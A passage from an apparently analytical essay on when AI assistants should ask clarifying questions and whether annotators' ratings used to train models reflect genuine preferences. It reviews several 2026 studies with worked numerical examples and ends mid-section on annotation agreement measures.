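CIGAsk, a method from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), comes closer to value of information. During training, it rewards a model for asking questions whose answers help it solve the task. After each reply from the simulated user, a second, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with and without that reply. The reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio is 3, its natural logarithm is 1.10, and the question earns 0.3 times that, or 0.33. This reward can be calculated only in training, where the correct answer is known.

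In one of the paper's examples, a user asked about a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model given only a prompt asked for "more context", received the same question reworded, and answered incorrectly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

That reward teaches a model what to ask but not when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng therefore add 0.3 to the score if the model asks about an ambiguous query. They subtract 0.3 if it asks about a clear query or fails to ask about an ambiguous one, and leave the score unchanged if it answers a clear query directly. On 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, the trained model asked a clarifying question for 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. Without the reward for timing, the figures were 17% and 4%. When the same base model was only prompted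 to decide for itself, it asked for 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones.

Only about 16% of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous. The trained model asks a question on 26% of clear queries, so out of 100 queries with that mix, it would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. Roughly three in five of its questions would therefore be unnecessary. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an interruption, and CIGAsk sets this trade-off during training.

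### Comparing asking with acting

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, makes the trade-off afresh at every turn and needs no training. Take one of the ambiguous questions from their tests: who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*? There is a film from 1947 and a remake from 1994, among other versions. REVOIR proceeds as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into probabilities.
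2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each possible meaning. The average of these ratings, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each meaning in mind, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average rating, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
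4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, REVOIR asks it, and starts again once the real reply arrives. Otherwise it gives the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a 70% probability to the user meaning the 1947 film and 30% to the remake. Naming Edmund Gwenn, who played the part in 1947, has an expected reward of 0.7. Asking which version the user means leads to a right answer, with a reward of 1.0. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for the extra exchange leaves 0.9, which is more than 0.7, so REVOIR would ask.

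Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, in which an assistant has to respect preferences it doesn't know, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among its examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the trained model could ask along the way.

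Part of this gain comes from giving REVOIR examples of other users' preferences, rather than from deciding well when to ask. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked. The examples therefore account for roughly seven points, presumably because they helped the model guess what people tend to want. The reduction in questions is the clearer result, since even without examples REVOIR needed only one-eleventh as many questions to match the assistant that always asked.

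### When a correction is cheaper than a question

So far we have assumed that the assistant has one chance to get things right, but a user who gets a long draft can often just say that they wanted a short one. The assistant then has to weigh the effort of answering a question, which always falls on the user, against the effort of making a correction, which is needed only if the first attempt is wrong.

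Let p be the probability that the first attempt is right, c the cost of a question and k the cost of a correction. If either one leads to a right draft, asking first earns 1 − c on average, and acting first earns 1 − (1 − p) × k. Asking is therefore better only if

c < (1 − p) × k

In the short-reply example, p is 0.8, so a question is worth asking only if its penalty is less than a fifth of the penalty for a correction. If both penalties are 0.05, asking first scores 0.95 and acting first scores 0.99. The question about length was clearly worth asking when the draft was final, but now it wastes a little time. If the assistant sends the email without showing it to the user, a mistake might carry a penalty of 0.5, and a question with a penalty of 0.05 is again worth asking.

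REVOIR includes corrections in its calculation. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning, and adds the reward it expects from a second attempt. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that values information gain instead of a better answer. Both used a small open model to answer ambiguous factual questions from a simulated user. The researchers also set how many words per message the user would read and write without penalty. The tight allowance was 100 words to read and 50 to write, and the loose one was four times that. The table gives the average number of questions and corrections per conversation, with a score for the final answer in brackets.

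| Method and word allowance | Answer is final | User can correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight | 1.94 questions (0.537) | 1.00 questions, 1.25 corrections (0.564) |
| REVOIR, loose | 5.57 questions (0.553) | 2.58 questions, 1.27 corrections (0.562) |
| Information gain, tight | 1.96 questions (0.526) | 2.24 questions, 1.39 corrections (0.560) |
| Information gain, loose | 9.06 questions (0.536) | 8.53 questions, 1.67 corrections (0.556) |

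REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, while the information-gain version asked about the same number or more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that allowing corrections also reduces the total input REVOIR needs from the user. That holds for every allowance they tried except the tightest, where questions and corrections together rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

The table also includes results with a stated penalty for taking up the user's time. With the loose allowance, REVOIR asked nearly three times as many questions when the answer was final, but its score rose by only 0.016. On the same scale, the model scored 0.495 without asking questions and 0.619 when it was given the right answer to reword. Most of the benefit of asking came from the first two questions.

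These differences in score are small, and a much simpler method came close. The same model, with no calculation and only a prompt to reason in writing before each step, scored 0.541 when the answer was final. It asked 3.8 questions, about twice as many as REVOIR did for nearly the same score, so REVOIR's main advantage here is that it bothers the user less.

### Several agents and one person

When one person runs several AI agents at once, each question also delays the others. Two coding agents might stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone a sales report should use and the other to ask whether customers can combine two discounts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

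In the model, every agent lacks one piece of information and may also have other work to do. In each period, it can search the records for the information, do other work, or wait, and it can do any of these while a question is pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the information before the person answers, it withdraws its question. The model assigns a penalty to every period that a task is late, every search, every notification sent to the person, and the time the person spends answering.

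A system could give each agent's question a priority score, based on how urgent the task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer by itself. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right, and give an example with three agents. Each period of delay costs 4 for agent A, 1 for agent B and 0.5 for agent C. The chance that the answer is in the records is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. The person is always available, and none of the agents has other work. The table shows the expected total cost when the person answers each agent's question first.

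| Answered first | A and B are waiting | A, B and C are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, because A's task is urgent and B loses little by waiting. When C joins them, the person should answer B first and let A search. A will probably find what it needs, which leaves the person free for C in the next period. If the person answered A first, B and C would probably both have to queue. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score computed for each agent separately would rank them in the same order both times.

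The best solution has to consider all the tasks together, which quickly becomes too much to compute, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with pairs. For every two tasks, they calculate how much the total penalty rises if the tasks share one person instead of each having its own. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two agents that can only wait have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period. The person answers the more urgent one first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, and sharing adds 2 to the total penalty. Each decision then takes these added penalties into account.

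On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this policy's average cost was 0.07% above that of the best possible policy. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than having every agent search once before it asks. These three rules are crude, and the saving was only 1.1% compared with a policy that weighs searching against asking for each task but ignores the queue. Most of the 18–31% saving therefore comes from weighing searching against asking, and little from coordinating the agents. Coordination matters more in larger groups, saving 12% with 48 tasks.

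The model also shows why asking few questions is not a good target. An agent with other work loses nothing by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits, whereas an agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one example, under the optimal policy, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. The second assumption rules out trying something and letting the user correct it, which REVOIR often selects. They ran a small trial on purchasing tasks with real language models and a script playing the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved an average of 11% over the one that ignores the queue. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.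 The savings varied widely, with only ten cases per setting.

### Whether models ask when they should

Current models differ a good deal in how much they ask when they can decide for themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very little once they set its reasoning effort above low. It apparently used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions in any setting, and almost none when users could correct it.

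Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often avoided the problem by covering several meanings in one answer. For the question about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the film. Its direct answers scored better than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. This may well be the best approach for a factual question, since reading three extra lines can take less effort than answering a question. But it doesn't work for an assistant that has to send one email or book one flight.

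Deciding whether to ask matters more for agents that work alone for a long time. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could do and removed information from the instructions, such as which dataset to use or what counts as a "top" customer. They kept 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks. Some were impossible without the missing information, but in others an agent could guess it some or all of the time. The agents could ask a simulated user who knew what was missing.

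On tasks requiring a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three attempts. With two pieces of information missing, it solved 39% of tasks, or 81% when it could ask questions. The corresponding figures were 40% and 77% for GPT-5.2, and 44% and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Being able to ask helped Opus 4.5 less when only one piece was missing, raising its success rate from 61% to 74%. Pu and colleagues suggest that a user has more to contribute when more is missing. Agents may also notice a large gap more easily than a small one. In a separate comparison of ways to remove information, agents often made confident wrong assumptions when given vague phrases such as "the file", and were more likely to ask when the information was omitted completely.

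Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. They base this partly on how much success rates improve per question, but a higher figure doesn't always mean a better agent. Suppose one agent asks one question and raises its success rate by 20 points, while another asks two and gains 30. The first gains more per question, but if each question burdens the user by the equivalent of 5 points, the second comes out ahead, by 20 to 15. An agent should therefore ask another question only if the benefit outweighs the burden, and Pu and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking may no longer hold.

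### Users who always answer

The main weakness of this research is that only OPEN was tested with real users. Language models played the user in the shopping, film, cooking and question-answering experiments, as well as in the tests of CIGAsk and LHAW. These simulated users always reply, tell the truth and have exact preferences, which the researchers wrote into their instructions. Li, Wu and Meng acknowledge that CIGAsk's training assumes a cooperative user who can answer accurately.

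This probably makes asking look better than it is. A real user may not know the answer, may skip the question, or may give any answer just to get past it. The penalty for asking is also invented. In the cooking tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1. The fact that some people dropped out of surveys with follow-up questions suggests that the penalty should be higher for some users, and it may need to rise with every question.

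Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a less helpful user, who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did at least about as well as the alternatives. With a small model, they raised the share of such replies to as much as 90%, and REVOIR's performance fell less than that of the assistants that relied on prompting alone. These results are only partly reassuring, because a brush-off is easy to recognise as uninformative. Someone who types "short, please" only to get rid of the question looks the same as someone who means it. The section on rote answers explains how such replies affect the value of the length question.

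They also compared the simulated user with nine members of a university, who read records of conversations, imagined that they had asked the question, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. When the simulated user accepted an answer, people did too in 64 of 71 cases, but when it rejected one, people would have accepted it in 10 of 18. The sample is small, and the people were judging answers to somebody else's question.

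In six of those ten cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The simulated user noticed and corrected the assistant, while a person would apparently have accepted the wrong answer. This weakens the case for acting first and waiting for corrections. In the example of the short reply, acting first earned 0.99 because the user always caught a wrong draft. If the user catches only half of the wrong drafts, acting first earns about 0.90, and asking first, at 0.95, is better again. Users easily notice that a draft is too long, but not that it gives the wrong delivery date. The assistant therefore also has to estimate how carefully this user checks its work, which may depend on how often it asks questions.

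## What a person's answer measures

The calculations in the previous section assume that the user has a preference and that the answer reports it with some error. Either assumption can fail, even when the user answers willingly. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers but have rarely checked whether those answers are preferences. It draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions, which suggests that a person may have no opinion, may form one only because someone asked, or may understand the question differently from whoever wrote it.

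### Answers from people with no opinion

Suppose the assistant writes "Thanks, received" to a colleague and asks the user to rate its warmth from 1 to 7. The user has never thought about it and doesn't care, but presses 5. That 5 is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

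The classic evidence comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which compared what the same Americans said about political issues in interviews two and four years apart. On several issues, people's first answers were a poor guide to their later ones. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, though they should have matched less well if people had been changing their minds.

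Asking people the same yes-or-no question three times, two years apart, can help distinguish real changes of opinion from guessing. Suppose 30% of people really change sides every two years. After four years, 42% will differ from their first answer (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Now suppose that nobody changes their mind, but 60% of people have no opinion and guess each time. Half of the guessers will differ from their first answer on any later occasion, so 30% of people will differ after two years and 30% after four. Converse's data looked more like the second case, but a vague question can also make people with real opinions answer differently from one interview to the next. Political scientists still disagree about how many people lack opinions.

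Non-attitudes make every answer weaker evidence for a system that learns from answers. In the earlier example, a yes to "Is this draft too blunt?" raised the assistant's confidence that the user likes gentle criticism from 50% to 89%. Suppose 60% of each kind of user have no opinion of the draft and say yes half the time. The chance of a yes then falls from 80% to 62% among users who like gentle criticism and rises from 10% to 34% among the others, so a yes raises the assistant's confidence only to 65%.

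### Preferences formed while answering

Other people form their view as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a constructed preference, and the best-known example comes from gambling. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe one pair as a 97% chance of winning $4 and a 31% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. The two bets have almost the same average payoff, about $3.85 and $3.93.

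Students who chose a safe bet over a risky one with a larger prize often put a higher price on the risky bet, even though people should put a higher price on the bet they would rather play. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so a large prize strongly influences the price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

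These contradictions were not careless slips. In an interview after the experiment, Lichtenstein questioned a student who had chosen the safe bet over the risky one all three times, yet had bid more for the risky one each time: 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safe bet. He told her he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. A developer who only repeated one of these questions would have found the student reliable, but would have reached opposite conclusions about which bet he preferred depending on whether the developer asked him to choose or to bid.

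Query theory, developed by Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan, suggests how the wording of a question can have such effects. In this theory, people work out an answer by asking themselves a series of questions, and they think of more reasons in response to the first than to later ones. The theory was first used to explain why owners ask more for an object than buyers will pay. Owners think first of reasons to keep it, and buyers of reasons to do without it. When researchers told owners to start with the drawbacks, the difference shrank or disappeared. If this applies to emails, a user asked "Is this too blunt?" would look first for harsh phrases, while a user asked "Is this clear enough?" would look first for vague ones. The same person might then ask for a softer draft after the first question and a firmer one after the second.

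The form of the question also matters when people judge chatbots. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people talk to four language models at once, then rank them and rate each one from 0 to 100. The rating and the ranking put the same model first in only 68.8% of trials. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but nearly a third of the time, the best model depended on which question the researchers used. (Some of these models were probably close to tied.)

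A constructed preference still carries some information. If a user picks the softer draft in three out of four situations, the assistant can treat this as a weak preference for softness. But it has usually seen only one of the four, and can't tell whether the user was responding to the draft or to the way it asked.

### One word, several meanings

People with settled views can still mislead a system if they use the same word to mean different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on.

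Suppose a user writes that their manager has criticised their work, and two annotators rate two replies for helpfulness. The first reply lists steps to take, and the second is sympathetic. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and rates the replies 80 and 40, while the other takes it to mean supportive and rates them 40 and 80. Both replies average 60, so the system learns that neither is better. Yet the annotators might agree that the first reply is more informative and the second more supportive. Asking about each quality separately would show this.

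If annotators understand a word like "helpful" differently, repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference, because each annotator would give the same ratings again. The developer should first fix the question in this case, but can adapt the system to each person when people actually want different things. The problem is smaller for an assistant with one user, because it can learn what that user means by "helpful", provided it doesn't fill gaps in its knowledge with what other people meant.

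### Asking the same annotator twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in two public datasets. The first, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the model they had scored highest, which gave two answers at a time for the person to rate. Participants got no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

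In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not rate any model's answers to the prompts.

Few datasets record the same person rating the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for near-repeats. Using a small language model, they represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of each pair of prompts, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs rated by the same person that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

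In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers sorted these pairs into four types, based on what the conversation was about, how good the answer was, how the scores differed, whether standards of judgement conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. The table gives an example of each type, with the scores one person gave the same answer.

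| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or carelessness) | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
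| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The greeting is the most persuasive case, because it is hard to think of a preference that would lead someone to rate "Hi there! How can I help you today?" near the bottom of the scale once and at the very top another time. The neutral reply about Kanye is weaker evidence, since a reader could reasonably find it balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

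### Checking the headline figures

The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, all of which the researchers selected because the scores differed. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also relied on their own judgement to sort the cases. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, but this result mostly follows from their decision to treat such content as giving people nothing to have a preference about.

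Some of the repeated ratings may also have been given at the same time, though the researchers describe them as coming from different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same text twice, especially in reply to a short message. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanked the model for its advice on investing, and the same reply was scored 100 and 50. That user probably did not send the same message twice and get the same reply both times. If both copies were on the screen together, the user may have thought they had to prefer one. The difference in scores would then reflect the interface, not whether opinions last.

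Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, people rated two different texts and may have had good reason to score them differently.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs, far above the 19.9% for all pairs together. The median seems to come from a much larger pool in the appendix, where the same cut-off of 0.9 yields 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The reported average gap of 23.7 points seems to come from the larger pool too, because it would be very hard to reach with the 683 pairs, four in five of which differed by less than 15 points. In PluriHarms, where both calculations use the same 673 pairs, the median and overall rates are almost equal, at 36.7% and 35.7%.

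The larger PRISM pool may consist mostly of different models' answers to the same message. Four answers to each opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would yield up to 48,066 such pairs. If a person scored two of those answers 15 points apart, they may simply have liked one better, so I wouldn't rely on the claim that the typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

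The 35.7% figure from PluriHarms has a similar problem, because it counts any gap of 15 points or more between two ratings as inconsistent, even if the researchers also considered the higher-rated prompt more harmful. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The researchers judged that the prompts in three of the seven pairs made equivalent requests, but that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its students. People rated the second prompt 22.7 points more harmful on average, and the researchers agreed that it was worse. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, going by the percentages in the appendix, the annotator gave the higher rating to the prompt that the researchers also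 considered more harmful.

A stricter count in the same paper is more useful. It includes only equivalent prompts rated more than 30 points apart, and other pairs rated more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction. By this count, 78 of the 673 pairs, or 11.6%, were inconsistent. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

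Even here, the prompts may not mean quite the same thing. Annotators as a group rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second. The wording alone could explain this, or they may have thought that "ignoring alarms" made the first request worse. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with reworded prompts, in which about 13% of the 15 participants changed a rating by at least 15 points.

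### Harm verdicts that change

Developers may care more about the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful than about individual ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses that verdict for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. If so, what a model learns to classify as harmful could depend heavily on which annotators the developer hired.

But "inconsistent" has another meaning in this analysis, which does not use repeated or similar prompts. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of the same annotator's ratings:

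Inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 0 means that the annotator rates everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the ratings. Suppose an annotator rates ten prompts about privacy and ten about money, and half of each are mild and half severe. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt 80 and every money prompt 20 has a ratio of 0. One who gives every severe prompt 80 and every mild prompt 20 has a ratio of about 1. The second annotator counts as inconsistent, but has applied a clear standard and arguably read the prompts more carefully.

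Annotators with lower ratios also rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But anyone who rates every prompt in a worrying theme close to 100 will have both a low ratio and a high average, so the link may partly reflect how the ratio works. The link also doesn't show that the stricter annotators are right.

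The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took the majority view, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts alone, the analysis covered about 91 prompts. If it combines both groups, the analysis covered about 150, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, and without that comparison we can't tell how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

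### Noise, averaging and inattention

One objection to the paper is that none of this requires new concepts, because developers already have statistical models that allow for unreliable annotators and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these models exist, but reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. A non-attitude contains nothing worth recovering, while a constructed preference is informative if the system has a record of how the question was asked. This seems right to me in principle, but a developer can tell the two apart only with extra data, such as answers to the same question in different words.

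Whether errors average out over many annotators depends on how people without an opinion choose their answers. Suppose 100 annotators compare a short reply with a long one. Of the 40 who have an opinion, 30 prefer the short reply and 10 the long one. If the other 60 guess and split evenly, the short reply still wins by 60 to 40, although its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale falls from ln(30/10), or 1.10, to ln(60/40), or 0.41. But if 45 of those 60 pick the long reply because it looks more thorough, the long reply wins by 55 to 45, and hiring more annotators would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

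Something like this may happen with real chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, every extra 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied by 1.57 the odds that people would choose it. Longer answers can be better, so this doesn't prove that people used length as a shortcut. But a shared taste for length would be a systematic error, and Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging may not remove errors of that kind.

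The simplest alternative explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and the type of content. I find this less convincing, because people are probably least attentive when they rate a greeting or a thank-you message, so inattention would also make the inconsistencies vary with the type of content. Someone who passes an attention check may also lose focus later, and the next section covers how effort fades over many questions. For some purposes the explanation doesn't matter, since a rating of "Hello" is equally useless whether the annotator had no opinion or wasn't paying attention.

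Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model. It could make the model worse if selecting by the ratio excludes people who pay attention to detail. Developers also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological measures barely predicted who had a high ratio.

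### When an answer does measure something

Ghafouri and colleagues expect answers to be reliable when people agree on what they are judging, already have a view, and are asked in a way that doesn't distort that view. These conditions usually hold when one option is clearly better. If only one of two drafts gets the customer's name right, almost everyone will prefer it, however the assistant asks.

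People also tend to give more stable answers to familiar questions. Someone who writes to customers every day probably knows whether they like to open their messages with small talk, but may have no view on how an AI system should discuss a political scandal. Developers particularly want people's judgement on unfamiliar questions about values, where answers are likely to be least stable.

A real preference should also last, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit the person's other views, and predict what they do. A user who says they like brisk emails should say so again next week and send the brisk draft when given the choice. Even a real preference can fail some of these tests if the person is still making up their mind.

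The best evidence that ordinary ratings contain real preferences comes from *PRISM-X*, because its 530 participants had all contributed to the original PRISM dataset two years earlier. When the researchers showed them what they had written then about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. (This was a request for agreement, which people tend to give, but fewer than half of them made any edits, and the edits were mostly small.)

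The researchers had also trained two models on the old PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that adapted to each person. In a blind comparison of first responses from four models, people chose the adapted model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. They chose the same model without this training 22.0% of the time, and a model that had only a written description of the person 17.7%. Ratings as noisy as PRISM's were good enough to train models that the same people preferred two years later. Part of the advantage came from longer answers, but the adapted model still had a significant lead over the untrained one after the researchers controlled for length.

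Most of the improvement came from preferences that people shared, since adapting the model to each person added little. In *PluriHarms*, by contrast, predictions tailored to each annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, so the annotators' disagreements were not just noise. Even the inconsistency ratio supports this, because the average annotator's ratings varied less within a theme than in random sets.

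Behaviour is a harder test to interpret. In *PRISM-X*, the model people said they liked best matched the one they turned to first or wrote to most in only about 30–39% of cases, not far above chance. Their stated preferences may have been weak. But people may also write more to a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding them, so a developer can't assume that behaviour reveals what they want.

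## How repeated asking leads to rote answers and silence

People with firm preferences can still give useless answers once they stop thinking about the question. Suppose an assistant asks "How did that read to you?" after every tenth email it drafts. The first time, the user rereads the email and says the ending is abrupt. By the thirtieth time, they may type "fine" without looking, or close the box without answering. The "fine" is a rote answer, given out of habit regardless of what they think of the email. Users are free to stay silent, but annotators usually have to answer to get paid, so boredom is more likely to make them answer by rote.

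### Satisficing

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the idea of satisficing to explain poor answers in surveys. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, lists the four steps that people shorten or skip when they satisfice. In the email example, they would be:

1. Comprehension: the user works out what the assistant is asking about.
2. Retrieval: they recall the email and how they reacted to it.
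3. Judgement: they combine those reactions into an overall view.
4. Response selection: they find words or a number to express that view.

According to Krosnick, people are more likely to take shortcuts when a question is difficult, when they are less able to think it through, and when they have little motivation. Some choose the first acceptable option, while others give every item the same rating or say they don't know. Any of these can also be an honest answer, since a user who rates all five drafts 6 out of 7 may have received five good drafts.

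Sending an identical prompt at a fixed interval probably worsens all three conditions. The wording becomes familiar, but the user has to judge every tenth email, perhaps an hour after sending it, and may have formed no view of it. The prompt also appears even when they are tired or busy. Motivation probably falls most. A user who complained about an abrupt ending and then got another one has learned that answering changes nothing. If the complaint did lead to better endings, the user may have nothing left to say.

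Li notes that satisficing is more common when questions are long or complex, or come late in a survey, when people are tired. This describes fatigue within one sitting, but a short question asked every week may tire people differently.

### What a rote answer is worth

In the earlier example about replying to a customer, the assistant estimated an 80% chance that the user wanted a short draft. Asking about length was worth 0.2, assuming the user always answered truthfully. Now suppose the user answers truthfully only half the time, and otherwise says "short" out of habit, whatever length they want.

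Out of 100 such emails, the user wants 80 to be short and 20 to be long. They answer "short" for all 80 short ones and, out of habit, for 10 of the long ones. The assistant gets the answer "short" 90 times, and 80 of those answers (89%) are right. The other 10 answers are "long", and all of them are right. If the assistant follows the answers, it writes the right draft 90 times, compared with 80 if it never asks. The value of the question has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. If a right draft saves the user ten minutes, the question must now take less than one minute to be worth asking, instead of less than two.

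The expected information gain falls faster, from 0.72 to 0.27 bits. The table also shows what happens if nine in ten answers are habitual.

| Answers that are a habitual "short" | Value of asking | Expected information gain | Chance that "short" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.72 bits | 100% |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.27 bits | 89% |
| Nine in ten | 0.02 | 0.05 bits | 82% |

An assistant that treats every answer as reliable would be certain in all three cases. When half the answers are habitual, it would write the wrong draft for one in nine of the emails the user called "short", and because it was certain, it would not check.

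Asking again may not help. Suppose instead that half of users always say "short" and the other half always tell the truth about a fixed preference. After a user has said "short" ten times, the probability that they want short drafts is still 89%, because users who want short drafts and users who answer by rote would give the same ten answers. An assistant that assumed each answer had an independent 50% chance of being truthful would be more than 99.9% sure.

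The habit may also grow stronger with each question. If the chance of a habitual answer starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points with every question, the value of asking falls by 0.02 each time. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the ninth question is the first that isn't worth asking. That point comes sooner if the user also finds each question more annoying than the last.

### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

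Real annotators do not report which of their answers are habitual, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) logged the time of every label that three students gave to tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students, native speakers paid by the hour, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After practising on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 from March to May.

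The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

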